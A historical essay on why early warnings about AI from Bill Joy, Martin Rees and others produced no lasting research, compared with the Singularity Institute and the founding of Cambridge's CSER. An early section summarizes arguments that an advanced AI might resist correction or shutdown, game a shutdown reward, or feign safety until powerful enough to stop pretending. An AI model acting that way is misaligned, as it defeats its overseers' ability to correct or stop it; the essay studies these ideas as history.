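# Why early outside warnings about AI produced no lasting research programs

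## The warnings, the institute and what counts as a lasting research program

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it concerns advanced systems that people might one day be unable to control. The field now has its own institutes, conferences, fellowships and funders, most of which date from after 2012.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine urging people to give up some dangerous lines of research, including AI. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published a book on threats to humanity in 2003, and Richard Posner, a US federal judge, published another in 2004. People this prominent could get their views into newspapers and speak to donors, but their warnings led to little research on preventing the danger.

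According to *Timeline of AI safety*, a public wiki, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on July 27, 2000. Hardly anyone had heard of it, but it kept working on the problem, and accounts of how AI safety began now give it a large place. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) starts its history of formal work on the subject with Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the same two men.

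Why did the obscure group leave more behind than the famous people did, and how much did its persistence matter? We cannot answer the second question just by knowing who wrote first, because someone else might have started the field a few years later if the group had not.

### The argument for worrying about advanced AI

The worry begins with the idea that machines may exceed human ability. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

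No one knows how fast this would go. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 Singularity Institute paper, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues described two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one, but the easy improvements come first, so progress gets harder. They expected the first pressure to outweigh the second, partly because there might by then be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the new software. The rest of the argument does not depend much on speed, because a slow rise past human ability leads to the same difficulties, though it leaves people more time to notice them.

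The next step is that a builder has to give the machine a goal, and the stated goal may leave out most of what the builder cares about. Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence, meaning a machine much more capable than the best humans in practically every field, with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The best plan for that goal is to turn the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. Limiting the goal helps less than one might hope. In Burden et al.'s retelling, a system told to make one million paperclips and then stop can never be wholly certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting with ever more equipment.

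Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the conjecture that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal. If it is right, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. A machine could also be dangerous without malice. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and warned instead that a powerful system may have other uses for the energy and materials people need to live.

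If people notice the mistake and try to correct it, the system may have a reason to resist. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources, to resist changes to the goal, and to keep itself running, since it cannot achieve the goal once it no longer exists. Such a system lacks what researchers call "corrigibility", the property of letting people correct it or shut it down.

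Adding an off switch does not supply this property, as Nate Soares and colleagues showed in work that Burden et al. summarize. Suppose, for illustration, that a system expects 10 points from doing its task. If shutdown earns it 0 points, it does better by blocking the switch, and if shutdown earns it 20, by provoking people into pressing it. Setting the reward for shutdown at exactly 10 also fails, because the system can then gain by gambling. An even chance of 20 points or none is worth 10 on average, but it is worth 15 to a system that can force a shutdown, and so collect 10 points, whenever the gamble goes badly.

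Testing may not reveal the problem either. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe system might imitate a safe one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, because people who recognized the danger would destroy it before it achieved its goal.

One weakness in these arguments is that much of the reasoning treats an advanced AI as a system that always picks the action with the highest expected score. Burden et al. observe that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously behave that way, and they leave open whether advanced AI would. Another weakness was timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but replied that nobody could rule it out and that with stakes this large it made sense to start early. That is a reasonable case for doing some research,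 but it does not give a probability of disaster, and a reader in 2000 could accept every step and still think the matter could wait.

### Older warnings

Very little of this was new in 2000. Alan Turing said in 1951 that at some stage we should expect machines to take control. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, told the readers of *Science* that a machine may act so fast that people learn too late when to turn it off, so they had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that machines able to transform science would arrive in 1978, and hoped that there would eventually be only one, under the control of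 the United Nations. By 1970 he wanted an association to consider the implications and the safeguards, and hoped that people would have discussed both thoroughly by 1980. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, quotes this appeal in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history he posted under the forum name lukeprog (2012). None of the three founded a research group on the problem.

Warnings from famous people sometimes lead to lasting institutions. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto on the hydrogen bomb. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) recounts how Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat then began the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs in 1957, which won a Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The comparison with AI is loose. Hydrogen bombs already existed in 1955, and Rotblat had worked on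 the project that built the first atomic bombs, while Joy and Rees were writing about machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Even so, the case shows that celebrity alone cannot explain why the AI warnings produced no lasting research programs.

### Warnings, programs and fields

A series of conferences such as Pugwash can last without being a body of research, so the terms need defining. A warning is a public statement that something may cause grave harm. A research program requires stated problems that several people work on for years, building on one another's results. A field consists of several research programs that share problems, venues, funders and a way of training newcomers.

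Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use a looser definition, under which a field is any recognizably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject. By that standard, one could argue that AI safety existed in the 2000s as a few dozen people who knew each other. The stricter standard puts its start in the mid-2010s. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also dates the formal beginnings of AI safety to that period.

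An "outside" warning is one from a person who did not belong to the rationalist and effective-altruist network, the linked communities around the Singularity Institute, the web forum LessWrong, and the charities and funders of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The label is partly hindsight, because the network barely existed when Joy published his essay. LessWrong dates from 2009, and effective altruism grew up after that.

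The term "AI safety" is the hardest to define. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two senses. The broad sense covers all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, while the narrow sense covers only or mainly research on catastrophic harm from future systems. They favor the broad sense and argue that the narrow one marginalizes useful work.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a study of commercial face-analysis software, which made most of its errors on women with darker skin. In the broad sense this is AI safety research, part of a tradition that *Studying People to Study AI* traces to the ethics of technology, the social study of science and safety engineering. That tradition owed the Singularity Institute little or nothing. If AI safety includes all such work, there is almost no puzzle, because a large part of the field would plainly have existed without the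 institute. If it means only work on loss of control, the study doesn't count, and the institute's role becomes a serious historical question. The narrow sense fits the subject better because Bill Joy, Rees and the institute were arguing about loss of control, but using it doesn't imply that such research is worth more.

### Five questions to ask of each case

The AI safety field today gives some idea of what a warning has to become to count as a lasting research program. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, points newcomers to a repository of open problems, two programs that pair beginners with mentors, a list of research institutes that offer long fellowships, a conference, a series of workshops and several grantmakers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is hostile to the movement and its origins, describes much the same arrangement, portraying an insular community with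 shared methods and overlapping funders that developed mainly outside universities. Since a supporter and a critic describe similar features, the picture is probably about right, and it suggests five questions.

1. Was there a problem that other people could work on?
2. Did anyone work on it full time?
3. Was there steady money?
4. Was there a way to recruit newcomers?
5. Was there a place to publish?

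The warning that machines may destroy us is alarming, but it doesn't give a graduate student a specific problem to work on. By contrast, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, divided the worry into five technical problems. One was "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A student can build a small example of this, try a remedy, and report whether it worked.

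Full-time work and steady money are related but separate. A professor with tenure can work on a problem for years without a grant, and a grant can pay for one conference and then run out. The amount of money also matters. In August 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, granted $5.6 million over two years to a new center at the University of California, Berkeley. Unlike a lecture fee, a grant of that size lets a group hire people and train students.

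Recruitment determines whether a program outlives its founder's interest in it. A program can publish outside journals. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks with a shared jargon. Forums let people read and extend each other's work quickly. They also found heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone comes to think alike. So a forum is enough for a "yes" to the fifth question, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of the work.

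The questions are biased because they come from looking at the effort that lasted, which is bound to score well on them. Money and recruits may also be results of success rather than causes, so it matters when each arrived. A row of "no" answers need not mean that somebody failed. Joy wanted people to stop certain research and never asked for a new research program.

### A timeline, 2000 to 2023

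Most of the dates below follow *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Joy publishes his essay (April). The Singularity Institute opens (July). |
| 2003 | Rees publishes *Our Final Century*. Bostrom publishes the paperclip example. |
| 2004 | Posner publishes *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Researchers hold a symposium on machine ethics, the study of machines that make or follow moral judgments. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis publishes *The Artilect War*. |
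| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong. A panel of the main American AI society discusses the long-term future of AI. |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found the AI company DeepMind. |
| 2012 | Deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, begins its rapid rise. |
| 2012–2013 | Rees and others set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. |
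| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind (January). Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. |
| 2015 | Researchers meet in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety (January). Elon Musk pays for a $10 million round of grants. OpenAI launches (December). |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears (June). Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opens the Berkeley center (August). |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic. |
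| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November). |
| 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, leaves Google and warns about AI (May). Twenty-eight countries sign a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England (November). |

The Cambridge entry covers two years because its founders announced the center in 2012, while the wiki dates its launch to July 2013.

Large grants and university centers devoted to AI safety cluster in 2015 and 2016, about fifteen years after Joy's essay and the founding of the institute. By then, Bostrom's book had brought ideas from the institute's circle to a wide public, and deep learning had made capable machines seem much nearer. Burden et al. credit both with drawing in researchers and money. The two came too close together to separate their effects by date alone.

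## Bill Joy and the call to give up dangerous research

In 2000 few people in computing had better credentials than Bill Joy. He had led the work on Berkeley Unix, an operating system that universities around the world adopted, helped found Sun Microsystems in 1982, and co-chaired a committee that advised President Clinton on information technology. When he warned that new technologies might wipe out humanity, newspapers covered the warning before the magazine carrying it went on sale. *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (Garreau, 2000) ran in the *Washington Post* on March 12, and a reader forwarded it that day to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started.

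### Why Joy thought research had to stop

Joy traced his alarm to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would turn into robots or merge with them. Joy had taken such talk for science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recounts how a passage in Kurzweil's forthcoming book then troubled him. It described people leaving more and more decisions to machines until they could no longer survive turning the machines off. The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

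Joy went on to build an argument about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, whose products might all copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ can keep spreading. He took his nanotechnology example from Eric Drexler, who had popularized the subject. Drexler had imagined artificial "bacteria" tough enough to outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days.

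Joy thought the danger was greater because the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and germ weapons had also tended to need large programs. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so governments could hardly confine the work to a few secret laboratories.

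Joy considered other ways out before he called for a halt. He argued that emigrating to space would abandon most people, and that the emigrants might take the danger with them. He also rejected shields, quoting the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who dismissed a national shield against missiles as nonsense. Clarke thought a total defense might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology would also produce weapons far worse than missiles. Joy feared, too, that Drexler's proposed nanotechnological immune system might attack the living world itself. He therefore proposed what he called relinquishment, holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He took hope from the United States, which had unilaterally given up biological weapons, and from the later treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

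Joy's claim that relinquishment is the only realistic choice depends on shields failing, and this is the least supported part of his essay. He discusses shields against missiles and nanotechnology. On germs and robots he writes only two sentences, claiming that shields would face similar difficulties and have side effects as bad as the threat. Vaccines and disease surveillance do not obviously fit that description.

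### The small part that AI plays

Joy's essay uses the words "artificial intelligences" once, in a sentence about Drexler's hopes for curing disease. Joy wrote about robots instead. He expected the computers of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might make an intelligent robot possible. He thought it would then be only "a small step" to robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

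Joy took his account of how robots would displace people largely from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter and energy until humans could not afford to live. He compared this to what happened when a land bridge joined the Americas and northern mammals displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

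This is a story about competition between species, and it contains no problem in machine design. Joy did not ask why an intelligent machine might resist correction or what goal its builder should give it, a question Wiener had raised in *Science* forty years earlier. He came closest to a design question when he wrote that his long struggle to build reliable software had taught him that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". Joy took this lesson as a reason for caution and did not go on to ask, as another computer scientist might have, how anyone could make an intelligent machine reliable.

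Joy had mentioned AI in one line of an earlier version of the argument, an October 1999 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the Academy printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He said that people might create artificial intelligences superior to their own within a century. By 2011 he remembered the essay differently, telling Alex Bochannek in *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011) that he had been writing about a small number of individuals committing terrorism.

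### The critics and Joy's replies

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that most of the dangers Joy described were real, and he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. But he thought Joy wanted to give up too much. He argued that abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology would deny treatments to the sick and drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would pursue it.

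Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular designs. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed that nanotechnologists never build devices able to replicate in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which a replicating device would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying a copy, so whoever ran the server could stop the copying. Engineers could analyze and improve designs like these. Kurzweil also listed intelligent machines among the dangers, but he had nothing comparable for them.

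Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, was harsher. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to it, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none because only the careful would obey it. His moral objection was that people were dying every day of diseases that the new technologies might cure.

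Max More also took AI more seriously than Joy did. He thought genetic engineering was an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. He noted that AI had received less attention than nanotechnology, and he wanted people to develop "preventative measures against rogue AIs". He didn't say what these measures might be, and he mainly hoped that people would merge with the machines. Even so, More, who was Joy's harshest critic, came closer than Joy did to calling for AI safety research.

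John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, doubted the forecast itself. Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* that people in the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators and treaties had since greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power, and genetically modified crops were meeting similar resistance. They thought worries about robots were premature because no computer had the learning ability or common sense of a five-year-old.

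A longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), added that anything that replicates depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they had with sanitation. It also cited an MIT conference on humanoid robots, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings as zero on a scale from zero to five.

The argument about robots is now out of date, because machines can learn and converse. The argument about society has held up better, but it depends on people like Joy, because regulators and protesters won't act until somebody raises the alarm. Brown and Duguid granted this, but they criticized Joy for having "thought little about how to respond".

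A different difficulty, raised in an MIT Technology Review article, is that early guesses about what a technology will lead to are usually wrong. Radar, for example, began as a military tool and became essential to air travel. If people can't foresee such uses, they can't tell which knowledge to give up.

Joy answered some of these points in interviews. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he rejected spending more on defenses. He said a defense against engineered viruses would have to be perfect and stop unknown viruses as well as known ones. He also doubted that society would adapt in time, because he thought technology was changing about a thousand times faster than culture, though he gave no evidence for that figure. As for the sick, he told Spencer Reiss in the 2003 *Wired* interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* that clean water would do more against disease than high-tech medicine.

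Joy did not settle his disagreement with Kurzweil, who thought they differed only over how finely to separate the research to give up from the research to continue. Joy never listed the research he wanted people to stop, so it is hard to tell how far apart they were.

### From campaign to venture capital

For a while Joy campaigned hard. The essay had grown out of work on global poverty at the Aspen Institute, a policy forum, and he had already raised its themes at two Aspen events. In October 2000, Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that Joy was producing at least one article or talk a week on the subject. Dixon also noted that Joy had few practical proposals other than relinquishment.

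One of Joy's proposals did lead to further discussion. He asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take up the new technologies as an extension of its work with the Pugwash conferences, which he thought had begun about fifteen years too late to prevent the nuclear arms race. According to the Academy's *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences*, it held meetings in 2000 and 2001 that covered genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A working group under Carl Kaysen of MIT also examined the claim, from Joy and others, that existing laws and institutions were dangerously inadequate.

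Joy's warning led to an organized inquiry, but the working group dealt with biotechnology, the part of his subject that already had experts. It could draw on molecular biologists and on specialists in science policy and international relations, whereas hardly anyone in 2001 was an expert on controlling intelligent machines.

Joy also published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon after the essay, and told Reiss in 2003 that he wished it had received more attention. When Reiss remarked that the essay had not covered what needed to be done, Joy replied, "If I had proposed a set of solutions, it wouldn't have been as striking." He was probably right, but as a result the essay became famous while the list, which gave people something to act on, did not.

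Joy had written two books and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The second offered prescriptions, but they did not satisfy him, so he was holding off. "You don't get two shots at something like this," he said. Waiting makes sense for a famous author who expects one hearing, but researchers often publish answers they know are incomplete, and other people find the faults and improve on them. Nobody could do that with Joy's prescriptions while he held back the manuscript.

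By the time of the interview, Joy expected no serious discussion until "a really big accident", and perhaps not even then. He wanted scientists to police themselves, with something like the Hippocratic oath.

Joy had left Sun that September, but not to work on the dangers he had described. He told Bochannek that he had done everything he wanted to do there and had become interested in energy efficiency and sustainability. In 2005 he joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which by 2011 had invested in fifty or sixty sustainability companies. Climate change had come to seem more pressing to him, and he could work on "the solution side" of it. He said that he was not very good at policy work and that it was depressing.

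In that account, Joy was choosing between policy work on the dangers and technical work on something else. Technical work on making intelligent machines safe doesn't come up, though few people were better placed than Joy to start it. He had told Reiss that he tried to work on things that would not happen unless he did them. By that standard, controlling intelligent machines was a better candidate than clean energy, which already had many engineers and investors.

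### Could relinquishment have become research?

Calling for a stop to dangerous research gives researchers less to do than posing a problem, because most people need only refrain. But a ban requires a way to check compliance, and Joy had the beginnings of a research program on that. He called verification difficult but solvable, and named some of what it would require. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and search computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to let inspectors in without losing trade secrets, perhaps under new protections for intellectual property.

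People can work on such questions for years. From about 1960, the US government paid for a great deal of earthquake research because a nuclear test ban required a way to tell underground explosions from natural tremors.

Joy wanted to enforce limits on dangerous research with a system like the one for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale. However, the 1972 biological weapons treaty provides for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after signing it. Limits on AI research would have been even harder to enforce. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground, but nobody in 2000 knew what dangerous AI research would look like from outside, or which of many projects on software and faster chips would lead to it. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a ban on advanced AI would fail partly because such work is easy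 to hide and has both civilian and military uses. He wanted to speed up research on friendly AI instead.

Research on verification also needs somebody who wants the results. Governments negotiating a treaty wanted the earthquake researchers' results, but no government was negotiating limits on robotics, and by 2003 Joy did not want governments to run the controls. Sun had made him rich enough to pay a few people to study the question, but there is no sign that he did.

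Verification eventually became a research topic for AI. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that governments could enforce rules on training large AI systems by monitoring the specialized chips involved. His scheme depends on the most capable systems needing thousands of expensive chips to train, which nobody could have counted on in 2000. A verification program for biotechnology might have been possible in Joy's day, but one for AI would probably have had to wait until people knew what to inspect.

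### The essay a quarter century later

In 2015, Common Dreams' *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us Revisited* still presented Joy's essay as a warning about self-replicating technologies that had slipped out of control. Readers have since turned it into a warning about AI. James Pethokoukis's *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* lists its subjects as AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, with AI in place of Joy's robots.

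Pethokoukis, who favors faster technological progress, does not find the essay prescient. He writes that Joy's nanomachines are still science fiction, that gene editing looks more promising than frightening, and that AI has only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate, mainly about jobs. That last point is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley Park declaration of 2023, which warned that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

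He also suggests that Joy may have got some of what he wanted. The US government's nanotechnology program, which began in 2000, never pursued Drexler's self-copying machines, possibly because of the fears the essay described. A simpler explanation, which Brown and Duguid gave at the time, is that nobody had a practical route from computer simulations to working devices.

Joy now has a stake in AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE*, which announces a talk by him on computing from 1975 to 2025 and beyond, describes him as the author of the *Wired* essay, a former clean-technology investor, and an investor in and unpaid adviser to the company Nodra.AI. He promised thoughts on managing technology, on climate change and on the future of "scientific and AI computing", and the announcement does not mention extinction.

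## Martin Rees, from a book in 2003 to a Cambridge centre in 2012

Martin Rees stayed with the subject longer than Joy did. His book *Our Final Century* came out in Britain in the spring of 2003, three years after Joy's essay, and in 2012 he helped found a research center at Cambridge that is still open. Of the famous outsiders, he is the most likely to have started lasting research, though it is less clear how much credit he deserves for the center's work on AI.

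### Even odds for civilization

The book's theme, as Rees (2015) explained in *How soon will robots take over the world?*, is that this is the first of the Earth's 45 million centuries in which one species can determine the fate of the biosphere. Rees had put a question mark after the title, but his publisher deleted it. The American publishers renamed the book *Our Final Hour*.

Rees gave civilization no better than an even chance of reaching 2100. Turney (2003) called this "pretty much guesswork" in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for the *Independent*. It was also unclear which outcome Rees was estimating. When the science website io9 asked him nearly ten years later whether the odds had changed, he said they were about the same, and that he feared something that would "significantly set back civilization". The interviewer had taken the figure to be humanity's chance of surviving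 at all, a much more extreme claim. A severe pandemic or nuclear war could set civilization back but leave billions of people alive.

Rees was most alarmed by "bio-error or bio-terror", because engineered viruses were closer to reality than the other dangers he described. He had publicly bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered germs would kill a million people by 2020. The other dangers included self-copying nanomachines, superintelligent robots, environmental disasters, asteroids and physics experiments that might go wrong.

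Rees had little patience with the people who took intelligent machines most seriously. In a 1993 essay, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had predicted a "singularity", when machines would outstrip people, and warned that humanity might not survive it. Burden et al. quote Rees as placing Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or even beyond it. He also compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful to heaven. Burden et al. think this skepticism was reasonable, since nobody yet had a formal theory or observations to support such large claims. But a student who read Rees in 2003 would probably not have concluded that AI was the danger to work on.

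Rees didn't offer much to work on elsewhere in the book either. The two main proposals Turney found were to reduce the gap between rich and poor and to tolerate surveillance of a kind known only in police states. Both are things for governments to do. After that, the book gradually turned to cosmology, and Turney ended the review hoping that somebody would soon make a more determined effort to find solutions.

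### How Tallinn came to worry about AI

The push for a research center came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found the internet phone company Skype in 2003 and sold his shares after eBay bought it two years later. According to Popular Science's 2018 profile, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn was looking for something to do in 2007 when he found Yudkowsky's online essay "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings, more than 1,000 articles and posts, and put them in order on his phone, then spent most of a year reading them. He emailed Yudkowsky, met him for four hours in a California café, and wrote the Singularity Institute a check for $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

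Tallinn's accounts agree with this. In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat* (2018), he said that the most persuasive argument for him was Good's idea of self-improving machines, which he had read about in Yudkowsky's posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He had said much the same in May 2011 to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of their phone call and emails, Tallinn named the institute as the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He put the probability of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits.

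He was less sure about the institute's research, which he told Karnofsky he knew little about. He said the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it began behaving abnormally. Karnofsky thought this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and now runs Anthropic, suspected that ideas such as "friendly AI" were so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened. Tallinn replied that with so much at stake, doing nothing would be much worse. He knew of between two and five research groups that cared about safety, and said the world needed many more.

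By the spring of 2011 Tallinn had invested in the young AI company DeepMind. He had a cause and money, and he wanted new research groups, but he did not have a university.

### From a taxi to a research center

That summer Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls Tallinn telling him that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds, because he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew of the intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business".

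The argument was old, but Price was impressed that Tallinn was the one making it. Tallinn used this effect on purpose. He said in 2018 that his career had given him a "brand" he could attach to arguments he thought were true but that people would not otherwise take seriously, and he gave Price as an example.

Price made his own case that machines may come to do what brains do, faster and better. He argued that human intelligence gives people control of their environment, but that its level is an accident of biology. A brain has to fit through a birth canal, for instance, and evolution had to build it from whatever existed before. Machines don't face these limits. Price asked people who doubted this how far machines could get, such as to the level of a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they drew the line, they would have to explain what biology did next that no machine could do, and Price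 had no idea what a plausible explanation would be.

This is a good argument that such machines are possible, but it gives no date for them. Price had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic about the danger as Tallinn was in the taxi, but he also saw no compelling grounds for confidence that people would come through in reasonable shape. He thought that was enough to justify concern.

Price already knew Rees, who was then master of Trinity College, and thought he might act as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn. Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, and the three agreed to set up a center. io9 reported on it under an early name, the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and the founders chose to concentrate on those from human technology.

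In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced the proposed Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or CSER, and newspapers around the world picked up the story. In *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, posted in 2013, CSER's acting manager acknowledged that the founders had made the announcement before they had premises or long-term money. Price then asked Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for help, and in January 2013 the two groups applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year program. By the time of the update, the application had passed two rounds and was waiting for a third.

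A humanities center at Cambridge agreed to house the new one. Tallinn's initial donation paid for lectures, workshops and fundraising, along with part of the time of the acting manager, who still worked at the Oxford institute. Tallinn initially spent close to $200,000, according to Popular Science.

### Why it took nine years

Rees had advantages that Yudkowsky lacked. He was president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from 2005 to 2010, and he ran one of the richest colleges in Cambridge. Perhaps he was too busy to act sooner, which would fit with the center following soon after he left the Royal Society, but high office also gave him a way to get research done. In 2009, under Rees, the Royal Society published a substantial report on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which many scientists then considered disreputable. Climate scientists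 had the expertise to write that report, but there were still hardly any such experts on intelligent machines, and Rees did not yet think that the subject deserved a report.

Embarrassment probably played a part. Rees told io9 that academics mostly ignored or dismissed the risks he cared about. In *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, an Associated Press report (Hui, 2012), Price said that people regarded the worry about AI as "flakey". He told the university that it would be an additional danger if "sociological reasons" kept serious researchers away. Tallinn remembered AI researchers of that time as "very dismissive" (Future of Life Institute, *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*, 2021). Still, embarrassment did not make such a center impossible, since Oxford had given Bostrom an institute in 2005.

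A better explanation is that Rees had neither an organizer nor a donor. Once Price and Tallinn got involved, it took about fifteen months to get from the taxi ride to a public announcement. Progress in AI can't explain the timing, because the taxi ride came a year before deep learning began its rapid rise. Rees could perhaps have found a donor himself in 2004, but he would have needed to show them a plan, and his book didn't contain one.

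### Whose research was it?

Rees's warning arguably did produce lasting research, though it took nine years. The centre studies biological, environmental and nuclear dangers as well as AI, much the same topics as his book, and he is still on its advisory board.

The AI work, though, traces back to Yudkowsky rather than Rees. Yudkowsky drew in Tallinn, who drew in Price. In his 2013 essay, Price called AI the case "that got me into this business" and noted that biotechnology gets most attention in Rees's work. The university's announcement opened with Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines, while Rees would not tell io9 which technology worried him most because he thought it premature to pick one. The difference persisted after the center was running. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then its executive director, told an interviewer for the Templeton World Charity Foundation that Rees was particularly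 worried about engineered organisms and bioweapons. When he discussed AI systems that people might be unable to control, he named Price, Tallinn and Stuart Russell.

John Burden, a former senior research associate at the center, had good reason to give Rees, one of its founders, a large part in the history by Burden et al. Yet Rees appears there as a skeptic rather than as one of the people who began the formal work. Rees later wrote about AI himself, but his article on robots dates from May 2015, after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and several years of rapid progress in deep learning.

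Tallinn cared much less about the center's other subjects. He told Popular Science that they were "really just gateway drugs", which might draw in people who worried about climate change and then persuade them to stay for AI. Tallinn feared AI, but his money helped open a center that studies the dangers in Rees's book. Without that money, research on those dangers might have started later too.

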